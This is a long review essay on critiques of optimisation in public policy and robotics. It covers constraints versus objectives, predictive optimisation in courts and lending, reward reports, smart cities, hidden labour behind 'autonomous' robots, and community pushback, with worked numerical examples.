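When a city requires every new housing development to include some rent-stabilised flats, a developer will usually treat the rule as a constraint on profit. If the rule requires 40 such flats in a tower of 200, and each earns less than an ordinary flat, the most profitable tower has exactly 40. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a value written as a constraint is often met only to the minimum required. A constraint rules options out but gives no reason to prefer one permitted option to another, so the choice among the permitted options depends only on the objective.

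They also describe a city that can provide transport in two ways. A private operator would maximise profit while giving poorer districts the access its contract requires. A public agency would maximise access while staying within its budget. Both plans take account of money and access, but the results can be very different.

The best plan for the grocery robots depends on which goal is maximised and which is treated as a constraint. Suppose the company can make 500 deliveries a day, earns £2 on each one in the town centre and loses £1 on each one to an outlying estate. If the council requires 50 deliveries a day to the estate, the company makes exactly 50 to maximise profit, and earns 2 × 450 − 50 = £850. If the council ran the same robots to maximise deliveries to the estate without making a loss, it would make 333 deliveries there.

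But the company would also make 333 if the council required it to. The low number comes as much from the level of the constraint as from its form, and councils often don't know how much a company could afford. A constraint is also the right form for some values, such as protecting people's lives, because few people would accept a higher risk of killing someone in exchange for faster deliveries.

### "Optimal" as a justification

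Laufer and colleagues argue that calling a policy on prison sentences or university admissions "optimal" without naming both the choice being made and the goal is a category error. They say that someone who does this may be trying to make a contested decision look technical.

Naming them is not enough either. If we replace "maximise" with "minimise", the worst decision becomes the optimal one. People can also choose an objective to justify a decision they have already made. For any decision d, an objective that is 1 for d and 0 for everything else makes d optimal. In practice, an organisation might just adjust a weight. A hospital that had already ordered robot B, for example, could subtract 50 deliveries for each near-miss and announce that B was optimal.

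This trick has limits if someone else fixes the form of the objective in advance. If the score rewards deliveries and penalises near-misses, no choice of weight can favour a robot that makes fewer deliveries and has more near-misses than a rival. A published formula therefore restricts what a company can defend, although the choice of weight still leaves it considerable freedom.

Laufer and colleagues support their argument with examples, which show that each problem can occur but not how often. They call for more empirical studies of how people use optimisation. Earlier research had looked at how people choose objectives in practice.

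### How a company chose its target

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe six months of fieldwork at a large American technology company, where one of them worked as a data scientist in 2017. A subsidiary they call CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its managers asked the data scientists to improve the quality of the leads, a goal that changed several times.

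- The business team decided that a good lead was a person who could get finance.
- Dealers had different rules, so a good lead for a particular dealer became a person whom that dealer would finance.
- Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so the team turned to credit scores.
- CarCorp had only rough score ranges, and only for about a tenth of its leads. Market analysis and word of mouth suggested that finance was much easier to get with a score above 500, so a good lead became a person with a score above 500.

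The data scientists then tried to predict which people were above the line. Many of the known scores were between 476 and 525, a range that straddled the line, and the best model did only slightly better than a coin toss. Free data from other sources did not help, and the team could not tell whether more data would be worth buying. CarCorp halted the project.

Each definition would have treated people differently. If CarCorp had matched people to dealers, almost everyone would have had some chance of reaching a dealer. With the cut-off at 500, someone who scored 490 might never have reached one, even if dealers had financed similar people before. But matching would have reproduced any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, so Passi and Barocas do not call it clearly fairer. They found that the team never explicitly debated the ethics of the choice. The available data, the cost of more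 data and the needs of the business shaped the target far more than ethics did.

Passi and Barocas studied one unfinished project in detail, choosing it because the changes in its goal were especially visible. They saw similar changes in the company's other projects. The case shows that an objective can emerge from a series of practical compromises without anyone choosing it as a statement of values.

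### What influential papers say they value

Researchers also influence what engineers optimise, because engineers borrow researchers' methods and measures of success. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) read the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They labelled more than 3,500 sentences by hand, noting every quality each sentence presented as desirable.

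| What the papers mention | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation to new data | 89% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Any need in society | 32% |
| Any possible negative impact | 2% |
| Justice, autonomy or respect for persons | 0% |

Only 4 per cent of the papers made a rigorous case that they met a social need. The share with at least one author from a company rose from 24 to 55 per cent in ten years. Birhane and colleagues argue that even technical-sounding values tend to favour those who are already powerful. This claim depends more on interpretation than the counts do.

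Pairs of readers agreed on 87 per cent of their labels for sentences but, after correction for chance, only moderately on which values each paper contained. Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose famous papers and do not claim that these represent the whole field. A short paper on a faster training method may also have little reason to discuss justice, so omitting the subject does not prove indifference to it. One of the two conferences began asking authors for a statement on broader impacts in 2020, after the last papers in the sample.

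*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) has since extended this kind of study to other parts of computer science, using software to detect values in abstracts. Software can cover far more papers, but Birhane and colleagues had already tested automatic labelling and found that it missed new values and favoured those that are easy to spot.

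### Predictions about individual people

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known recent attack on optimisation in public life, but it covers only "predictive optimisation", the use of machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person. One example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A delivery robot's route planner does not fit the definition, because it makes no decisions about individuals.

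Wang and colleagues collected 387 articles, reports and web pages, including the top 100 results for the word "algorithm" in the *New York Times*, papers from a machine-learning conference and descriptions of data science contests with prizes above $50,000. They found 47 possible cases and chose eight that were still in use, well documented, widespread and had serious effects on people. The eight systems assess defendants, families, job applicants, students, borrowers, patients, people at risk of suicide and applicants for life insurance. Wang and colleagues checked each system against seven objections.

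| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | High bail for a defendant who seems likely to reoffend can itself make reoffending more likely |
| The target is not what people care about | Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the records show who was arrested |
| The training data come from somewhere else | Courts across the United States use a tool based on a small sample from Ohio |
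| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A model with two inputs did about as well as COMPAS, which had 137 |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | Equal reliability for two groups can mean unequal rates of false alarms |
| People cannot effectively challenge the result | Defendants cannot correct errors in the records that COMPAS uses |
| People change their behaviour to suit the measure | Job applicants fill their CVs with words from the advertisement |

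The objection about unequal errors is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose 50 of every 100 people in one group would reoffend, and 20 of every 100 in another. In both groups, a program flags 60 per cent of those who would reoffend, and 60 per cent of the people it flags would do so. In the first group it flags 50 people, 20 of whom would not reoffend. In the second it flags 20, 8 of whom would not. So among people who would not reoffend, the program wrongly flags 40 per cent in the first group (20 of 50) but only 10 per cent in the second (8 of 80). Nobody can work out from the data which kind of equality matters more, so someone has to decide.

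Wang and colleagues found some evidence for all 56 combinations of objection and case. They rated the evidence concrete in 22 and partial or circumstantial in the other 34. Two of the most studied systems, COMPAS and a program that predicts child maltreatment in Pennsylvania, account for 12 of the 22. Wang and colleagues attributed the gaps in evidence to secrecy and a lack of research, and concluded that developers should have to show that such systems are not harmful.

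The high rate of matches is not surprising, because the search was likely to turn up controversial systems and the seven objections came from earlier controversies. In the abstract of their 2023 draft, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues called predictive optimisation "presumptively illegitimate", but in the published abstract (2024) they write instead that its problems "cause it to fail on its own terms". The newer claim is easier to test, because it is about whether the systems are as accurate, fair and efficient as their developers promise.

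### Bringing side effects into the model

If an optimisation harms people it leaves out, an obvious remedy is to include them. Economists call an effect on outsiders an externality and have methods for putting a price on it. In *Rethinking Optimization*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025) combine these methods with systems thinking, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another over time. They use economics to work out who was affected and how much, and systems thinking to decide when and where to include those effects. They apply this framework to harm caused by ignorance, error and a preference for short-term goals.

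Suppose the first grocery robot on a street earns £10 an hour, the second £9, the third £8 and so on. The company will put ten robots there, because an eleventh would earn nothing. If each robot also costs pedestrians £4.50 an hour in lost time, and the council makes the company pay this, the company will stop at six.

Now suppose some people start to avoid the street because of the robots. Fewer pedestrians lose time, so the measured cost of each robot falls to, say, £2.50. The optimum under the formula is then eight robots, even though the lower cost is itself a sign of harm. A purely economic analysis could in principle count the people who have left, but only if the analyst thinks to look for them. Prices are also a better measure of lost minutes than of a wheelchair user's right to use the pavement at all.

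### The case for writing objectives down

Defenders of optimisation can reply that a written objective makes these faults easier to find and correct. In the case of the health program, for example, Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the cause of the bias because they could see what the program predicted. They then worked with its manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent.

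Unwritten human standards are much harder to examine. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had to send employers almost 5,000 invented CVs to show that applicants with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more calls than those with black-sounding names. Even then, they could not tell what the employers were thinking or how to change it. Mullainathan, who was also one of Obermeyer's co-authors, concluded in 2019 that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people.

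Critics who reject a flawed program have to consider what will replace it, because most of the seven objections apply to judges and officials too. Judges and officials also predict from incomplete records, and the arithmetic of unequal false alarms applies equally to them. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimated from bail cases in New York City that an algorithm could have jailed up to 42 per cent fewer defendants before trial with no increase in missed court appearances.

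Optimisation can also quantify a compromise. In the grocery example, the software would show that each further delivery to the estate costs the company £3 of profit, because it gives up £2 on a delivery in the centre and loses £1 on the new one. Councillors could then argue about whether £3 was too much, whereas without a model the company could just say it was doing its best.

This reply is strong, but it works only if people can see the objective and have the power to change it. Obermeyer and colleagues described their access to the program's objective as unusual. COMPAS belongs to a private company, and Wang and colleagues cite research that found even experts could not properly understand its models. Fixing a program also does not widen the set of choices it compares. For example, an algorithm can help a court choose whom to jail, but some defendants miss court only because they forget,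 and researchers have found that reminders reduce missed appearances.

The transparency that defenders of optimisation praise comes from publishing a rule, and the rule doesn't have to optimise anything. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American states gave priority to broad groups, such as older people and healthcare workers, instead of ranking everyone by predicted risk of death. Wang and colleagues point out that the public could understand and debate these rules, and that people could work out roughly when their turn would come.

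### The same questions for satisficing

Somebody has to set a satisficer's threshold, and may do it as casually as anyone sets a weight. CarCorp's threshold of 500, for example, was based partly on hearsay. According to Wang and colleagues, supporters of algorithms complain that organised groups can get their members added to the list of people who qualify for public help, and that officials seldom test whether the list serves its purpose. A threshold can also justify a decision already made. A council with a favourite supplier can write its specification around that supplier's robot and announce that only one bid met the standard.

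A threshold also fails people who need more than it guarantees. Suppose the council requires grocery robots to leave at least 1 metre of pavement clear. *Inclusive Mobility*, the British government's guidance on accessible streets, gives the width needed as 0.9 metres for a wheelchair user, 1.1 metres for a person with an assistance dog and 1.2 metres for a blind person being guided. The rule would leave enough room for the wheelchair user but not for the other two. It would also give a company no credit for leaving 2 metres, whereas an optimiser with a term for clear space would reward the extra width.

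Finally, Herbert Simon expected people to raise their aspirations when good options were easy to find, but a threshold in a contract stays the same until someone raises it. The company that has to meet the threshold is usually trying to maximise its profit, so it treats the council's idea of good enough as a constraint. In the case of the rent-stabilised flats, for example, the city wanted enough affordable homes and the developer provided the minimum.

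Officials can plan for this by scheduling increases in the standard. The European Union cut its nitrogen oxide limit for new diesel cars from 0.5 grams per kilometre in 2000 to 0.08 in 2014. But raising a standard does not prevent cheating. Volkswagen met the limits on many of its cars by installing software that recognised the official test and reduced emissions only during the test.

Wang and colleagues suggest allocating scarce university places or research grants by lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. This is satisficing followed by a random choice. It suits cases where nobody can reliably rank the people who qualify, and it avoids pretending that small differences in predicted success are meaningful. People just below the minimum still get nothing, so they need a way to dispute where it is set.

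### Reward reports

Wang and colleagues list 27 questions that developers should answer before deploying a predictive system. Other researchers have proposed the "reward report", a continuing record of what a system optimises. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) presented it as a companion to two existing kinds of document, datasheets for data and model cards for trained models.

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues developed the idea into a template in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They argue that a model card describes a system at one moment, while many systems change as people use them and as their makers retrain them, so a reward report has to change too. Designers state what they are optimising, why they chose it, what they expect to happen and what evidence would prove them wrong. Once the system is in use, they update the report to record what they have revised.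 *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) describes two of a reward report's six sections. "Optimization Intent" covers performance measures and ways the system might fail, and "Institutional Interface" covers which outside bodies the system will deal with and how it will answer to them.

A report on the grocery robots might first state that the company minimises delivery time, with a penalty for touching anyone, because it expects people to have enough room to pass. It would add that the company will reconsider if more than one person a day has to step into the road. Three months later, provided someone had counted them, an entry might record that four people a day were stepping into the road and that the company had added a penalty for blocking the pavement. A resident could then see which value the formula had left out and when the company noticed.

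Gilbert and colleagues wrote a full example themselves for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot made by Meta, and shorter ones for a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic control project. They invited others to contribute more. No large AI company appears to publish reward reports for its products routinely, whereas most publish some form of model card. The nearest thing in common use is a public statement of how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company has revised several times since 2024. The Model Spec does not include the rewards that OpenAI uses in training.

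## Optimisation as a cultural ideal: critics in the humanities and social sciences

A reward report helps people argue about what a system should optimise, but it assumes that the system should optimise something. Some scholars in the humanities and social sciences question that assumption. They argue that optimisation is both a technique, used for example to find a delivery robot's fastest route, and a cultural ideal of what machines, cities and people ought to be. According to this ideal, every street, working day and night's sleep has a best version, which people should keep trying to reach. *Optimizing Our Networked Lives* (McKelvey, Carmi and colleagues, 2020) opens with a *New York Times* headline from that year: "Don't just live your life, optimize it".

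Most of these scholars interpret speeches, research papers and interviews, and few count or measure anything. Their method can show how people talk about optimisation, but it gives weaker evidence about how that talk affects machines and people.

### Cities that are never finished

In November 2008, during the financial crisis, the chair of IBM gave a speech in New York about a "smarter planet", where networks of sensors and computers would help humanity survive emergencies. In *The Smartness Mandate*, Halpern, Mitchell and Geoghegan treat the speech as a clear statement of smartness, an ideal that had already spread to phones, houses and cities, and they call optimisation its "key operation".

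Earlier planners such as Le Corbusier had a particular form of city in mind. Halpern and Mitchell (2023), in *Rethinking Smartness*, point out that a smart city has no final form, because it has to keep adapting to whatever happens, and its residents have to adapt with it. In Songdo, a new South Korean city designed with sensors throughout, engineers admitted to Halpern and colleagues that the system did not work, but said they could fix the problems in the next version, elsewhere. Halpern and colleagues concluded that every smart city is a demonstration model for a later one, and that smartness has no clear measure of success or failure.

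This is hardly optimisation in the mathematical sense, because there is no fixed objective. Suppose a city tracks car delays, bus delays and noise, each with an index that starts at 100, where lower is better. Each month it cuts one index by 10 points and lets the other two rise by 5. If it works on each in turn, all three are back at 100 after three months, although the city could truthfully have announced an improvement every month. Residents would have noticed the lack of progress if the city had published one measure and a target in advance.

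Constant revision can still be sensible when conditions change. Halpern and Mitchell say that the real opposite of smartness is omniscience, and they find it hard to object to the basic idea of learning from everyone's knowledge. They criticise advocates for presenting smart technology as the only protection against disaster, which makes anyone who declines it look reckless. A speech, some advertisements and interviews at one site are reasonable evidence of how advocates talk. Showing that smart cities in general lack measures of success would require reading contracts from many cities.

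### Optimisation outside mathematics

Media scholars distinguish the technique of optimisation from the institutions that give it authority and the habits it encourages. Optimisation can gain authority before it is practical. In the late 1940s George Dantzig's group at the US Air Force modelled the Berlin airlift as an optimisation problem, but no available computer could solve it. For years the Air Force relied on simpler, non-optimising models, which gave comparable results.

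The evidence about habits comes mainly from interviews. *On optimization* (2025) draws on 66 interviews over eight years with data scientists, software engineers and writers at BuzzFeed and Upworthy, two American websites known for widely shared stories. It argues that working for such a company means optimising. The interviews are good evidence of how those employees understood their jobs, but both companies depended heavily on clicks, so the argument may not apply to a hospital or a robot factory.

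*The unremarked optimum* (2021) examines founding works on computer databases and argues that they encoded whiteness as an ideal that nobody remarked on. A close reading can support a claim about the assumptions in those texts, but researchers would have to test a particular database to find out whether it treats people unfairly.

Critics objected to optimisation as a cultural ideal before there were computers. *Counting What We Eat* (Sutton, 2025) begins with the sociologist Georg Simmel, who wrote in 1903 that science and the money economy shared an ideal, "to transform the world into an arithmetic problem".

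In *The False Promise of Optimization*, a talk about her book *Optimal Illusions*, the applied mathematician Coco Krumme (2023) argues that streamlined systems are less resilient and more likely to fail, a claim engineers can check. Among other things, these systems lose slack, or spare capacity.

Suppose requests for a hospital robot arrive at random, and deliveries take 5 minutes on average but vary widely. In the standard model of such a queue, the average wait is b/(1 − b) times the average delivery time, where b is the share of the day the robot is busy. The average wait is 20 minutes when b is 80 per cent and 95 minutes when b is 95 per cent. A manager who maximises deliveries per robot will remove the idle time that kept the queue short.

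An optimiser will, however, keep some idle time if its objective includes waiting, as with the spare hours in the workshop's plan. Krumme's warning is therefore strongest against people who optimise a measure of efficiency that ignores delays and breakdowns. Publishers Weekly's review of her book *Optimal Illusions* complained that she never defines optimisation. The definition matters here because optimising in the everyday sense usually means cutting slack, which mathematical optimisation can preserve.

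### The people behind an autonomous robot

The American anthropologist Lucy Suchman worked for two decades at Xerox's research centre in California. She argues that when engineers describe a robot as autonomous, they leave out the people who build, demonstrate and maintain it. In *Human–Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), she recalls visiting Kismet, a robotic head from Rodney Brooks's laboratory at MIT, famous for responding to people with apparent emotion. She had seen videos of it interacting convincingly with its designer and selected visitors, but nobody in her own party could get it to behave intelligibly.

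Gemeinboeck (2017), in *Creative Robotics*, describes a similar experience at a robotics conference. A child-sized robot called Pepper complimented her, in English, on her dress and shoes. She answered, then began to wonder whether it understood her and asked an engineer, who said it understood only Japanese. She suspected she had heard a recording, either random or chosen by an engineer.

Jutta Weber, a German philosopher of technology, has studied the kind of robotics that followed Brooks, in which engineers say that behaviour "emerges" or "evolves". She argues that these engineers have turned tinkering into a method, in which they let a machine behave unpredictably and then keep what is useful. Saying that the behaviour organised itself leaves out the people who decided what was useful, and for whom.

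In a 2016 chapter on autonomous weapons, Suchman and Weber traced how the meaning of "autonomy" had changed. Philosophers used the word for a person's ability to choose their own principles, while roboticists use it for a machine's ability to act without continuous human control. A weapon that picks targets has autonomy only in the roboticists' sense, because people wrote the categories it uses. Suchman and Weber proposed that we treat autonomy as a property of a particular arrangement of people and machines, and then ask who is responsible for what within it.

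A buyer should therefore count the staff time a robot uses. Suppose a hospital's robot makes 130 deliveries a day, but nurses have to free it from a doorway ten times, which takes five minutes each time. The manufacturer may advertise the robot as autonomous, but it uses 50 minutes of nurses' time a day.

Researchers have watched people do the hidden labour that robots require. *Designing with Fallibility* (Muravyov and Cila, 2026) cites studies of care homes in which staff reset robots, explained their malfunctions and comforted upset residents. It also cites a study of the Roomba, whose owners had to tidy the floor before it could clean. These observations make the claim about hidden labour one of the best supported in this literature, but they do not show that robots create more work than they save. Testing that would require comparing the time people spend on this labour with the time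 the robots save.

### When evolution gets the credit

Halpern and Mitchell write that smartness can appear to be "nature's command" for two reasons. Advocates present it as the only way to survive ecological disaster. Many of its learning methods also copy evolution, so adopting them looks like continuing what nature already does.

The same metaphor can protect a single design from criticism. Suppose a company evolves delivery robots in simulation and scores each one on deliveries per hour. After 500 generations it has a fast, narrow robot that frightens pedestrians, and a spokesman explains that evolution produced it. His account of the procedure is correct, but it omits that the company chose which parts could vary, when to stop, and a score that did not penalise robots for frightening pedestrians.

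Calling the score "fitness" helps to hide these choices. The company chose its robots' score and deliberately selected for it, whereas nobody chose biological fitness as a goal, and biologists dispute whether natural selection maximises it. Without the metaphor, the spokesman would have to say, "We kept the designs that made the most deliveries," and a listener might then ask why the company counted nothing else.

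People also talk about whole industries this way, for example when they call humanoid robots the next step in the evolution of automation. In *Robots That Look Like Us*, Dégallier Rochat (2025) argues that the human shape is a choice that its promoters present as progress. She compares humanoids with collaborative robots, or "cobots", which use the same underlying technology. A cobot is often just an arm that works safely next to people. A worker can reprogram it by guiding it through a movement, though this flexibility comes with some loss of speed.

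Most factory floors are flat, so legs add cost and instability without much benefit. Dégallier Rochat reports an estimate that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, costs five to ten times as much as an ordinary cobot. Fiction may explain some of the appeal of humanoids. In *Reading Robots*, DeFalco (2025) notes that robot designers often name films such as *Wall-E* as inspiration.

Customers make choices too. Rethink Robotics, which Brooks co-founded, had trouble selling its first cobot. According to a former investor, firms wanted a cheap robot that would repeat one task, and had little interest in a machine their own workers could reprogram.

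Makers of humanoids reply that their robots will be able to use stairs, doors and tools designed for people, and that one model could do many jobs. This is a better argument than an appeal to evolution, because a factory owner can test it against the factory's own floors and tasks.

### Papers that present robots as inevitable

In *Robots are Increasingly*, Gamboa (2025) made a poem from the opening sentences of nearly 50 papers in the library of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main international society for computing. Together, the sentences portray robots as present everywhere. She listed the papers as a group because she was criticising a shared habit, and she quoted a similar sentence from one of her own earlier papers.

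Gamboa's main objection is that such a sentence narrows the questions that follow. If a paper begins by stating that people will soon meet robots in lifts, the obvious research question is how the robots should behave there, and the question of whether they should be there never comes up. She argues that this makes alternatives harder to imagine.

She also disputes the facts. Companies have discontinued several well-known social robots, including Jibo and the $800 children's companion Moxie, and production of Pepper stopped in 2020. But she accepts that vacuum cleaners, lawn mowers, factory arms and surgical robots have been fairly successful. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, more than twice as many as ten years earlier. A claim that "robots" are on the rise may therefore be true of factory arms but misleading in a paper about robot companions.

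The poem shows that the habit exists but not how common it is, because Gamboa chose sentences that fitted her theme and gives no sampling method. A researcher could find out by counting how many of 200 randomly chosen papers contain such sentences. Testing whether these sentences narrow people's imagination would require an experiment in which only some participants read one before all of them propose research questions.

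### Designing with robots that fail

An optimiser treats a robot's failures as faults to reduce, but some designers see them as something they can use in a design. In one experiment that Muravyov and Cila cite, researchers deliberately made a robot make mistakes and found that this could make people like it more.

Muravyov and Cila support this interest in fallibility but ask who decides that a robot has failed. They argue that researchers usually decide, using their own severity scales, and then record users' laughter or eye movements as data. In one study of robot errors, the researchers excluded four participants because they might not have noticed the failure. That was reasonable in an experiment about reactions to failure, but outside the laboratory an error that someone doesn't notice may not matter to that person.

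Muravyov and Cila found that researchers study robot failures mainly to get people to accept robots and to protect the money that robots could earn. Failures that affect neither acceptance nor earnings may get little attention. When Starship put delivery robots on American university campuses, some students started a petition against them and others used them in pranks. The designers mainly responded by adding lights, polite phrases and signals of what a robot was about to do. Muravyov and Cila think this dealt with surface problems and didn't address who gets to decide what happens in a shared space.

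They suggest that research teams could record how the assumptions behind an experiment might affect robots in use, somewhat like a reward report. Alternatively, a team could first imagine the kind of fallible robot that people would want, then choose research methods to suit it. They add that a failure is sometimes a sign that a robot is wrong for a place, and that the right response may be to remove it. This option would be a useful addition to satisficing, because someone whose search fails could then decide that the job does not need a robot, as well as lowering the standard or continuing to look.

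Their article is an interpretive review. They started from existing surveys of robot failure, followed citations by hand, and favoured leading conferences and journals. They say they did not aim to be comprehensive or to generalise, so their "usually" reflects judgement rather than a count. They also did not test whether teams that follow their advice build better robots.

### Pushing back from outside

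People affected by an optimising system often have no say in its design. A researcher interviewed by Phenomenal World (2019) distinguishes older computer systems, which mainly gathered information, from newer ones that use people's reactions to optimise for various goals. Refusing to share data may protect someone from the older kind, but a navigation app can fill a street with traffic even if nobody who lives there uses it.

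In 2020 Bogdan Kulynych, Rebekah Overdorf, Carmela Troncoso and Seda Gürses proposed "protective optimization technologies" for people in this position, tools that let them reduce the harm a system does to them without the help of the company that runs it. One of their cases was Leonia, a small New Jersey town near the George Washington Bridge, where apps were sending commuters down residential streets. In January 2018 the town closed about 60 streets to outsiders at rush hour, but a judge overturned the ban that August.

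Kulynych and colleagues looked for a less drastic answer. An app sends drivers through the town only when that is faster than staying on the main road. The town can slow some streets, for example by lowering speed limits, until the shortcut no longer saves time. The problem is to find the cheapest set of changes that does this.

Suppose the main road takes 20 minutes, a shortcut along Elm Street takes 17, and another along Oak Street takes 18. Both shortcuts also use Mill Lane. The table shows two ways to remove their advantage.

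| Plan | Streets changed | Residents' trips affected each day | Residents' delay each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Mill Lane by 3 minutes | 1 | 3,000 | 9,000 minutes |
| Slow Elm Street by 3 minutes and Oak Street by 2 | 2 | 800 and 500 | 3,400 minutes |

The town should slow Mill Lane if it wants to change as few streets as possible, or Elm Street and Oak Street if it wants to waste as little of its residents' time as possible. So the town has to choose an objective, just as the app's designers did. Slowing streets may also move the harm elsewhere, because the drivers will stay on the main road or go through the next town. If the extra traffic slows the main road to 25 minutes, both shortcuts will save time again.

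In another case, Kulynych and colleagues calculated which people could take out and repay loans so that a lender's program, once retrained on the results, would stop rejecting similar applicants. The loans cost money, and the lender might notice. Both cases are calculations on data, so they show that such tools are possible but not that a community has used one successfully.

Ordinary politics has worked better. Gamboa cites Canberra, where residents organised against the noise, safety risks and loss of privacy from delivery drones run by Wing, Google's sister company. Their campaign led Wing to stop flying in the area and prompted a parliamentary inquiry. This is a single case, but it contradicts the idea that people can only adapt to robots.

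### Is the metaphor harmless?

Engineers can reply that words such as "evolve", "autonomous" and "optimal" are shorthand. A specialist who reads that a robot evolved knows that somebody wrote a fitness function, and using a different word would not change the program. This is a fair answer to a critic who infers an engineer's beliefs from a technical term.

It works less well with the public. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, published a survey of about 2,000 drivers, who were given only the names of five driver-assistance systems. All five required the driver's constant attention, but 48 per cent of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 per cent or fewer for each of the others. The survey measured opinions, not driving, but it suggests that a name can change what people expect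 of a machine. A similar survey could test whether people are less likely to question a design if its makers call it "evolved" or "optimal".

Engineers also reply that efficiency has done people a great deal of good. Krumme partly agrees, saying in *Coco Krumme publishes new book with Penguin Random House* (Hindi, 2024) that the mindset of optimisation "can create amazing things" but can also blind people.

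Kidney exchanges are one of the clearest examples of the benefits of optimisation. A man may be unable to give a kidney to his wife because their blood types are incompatible, but he could give it to a stranger whose sister can give one to his wife. Suppose four such pairs have joined a scheme, and the first can swap with the second, the second with the third, and the third with the fourth. An official who accepts the first workable swap might match the second pair with the third, and only two patients would get kidneys. An optimiser would match the first pair with the second and the third with the fourth, so all four patients would get one.

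Several countries use optimisation to arrange kidney exchanges among many patient-donor couples. Officials still have to decide whether to count every transplant equally or give priority to patients who are hard to match. But refusing to optimise would leave some patients on dialysis who could have had a transplant.
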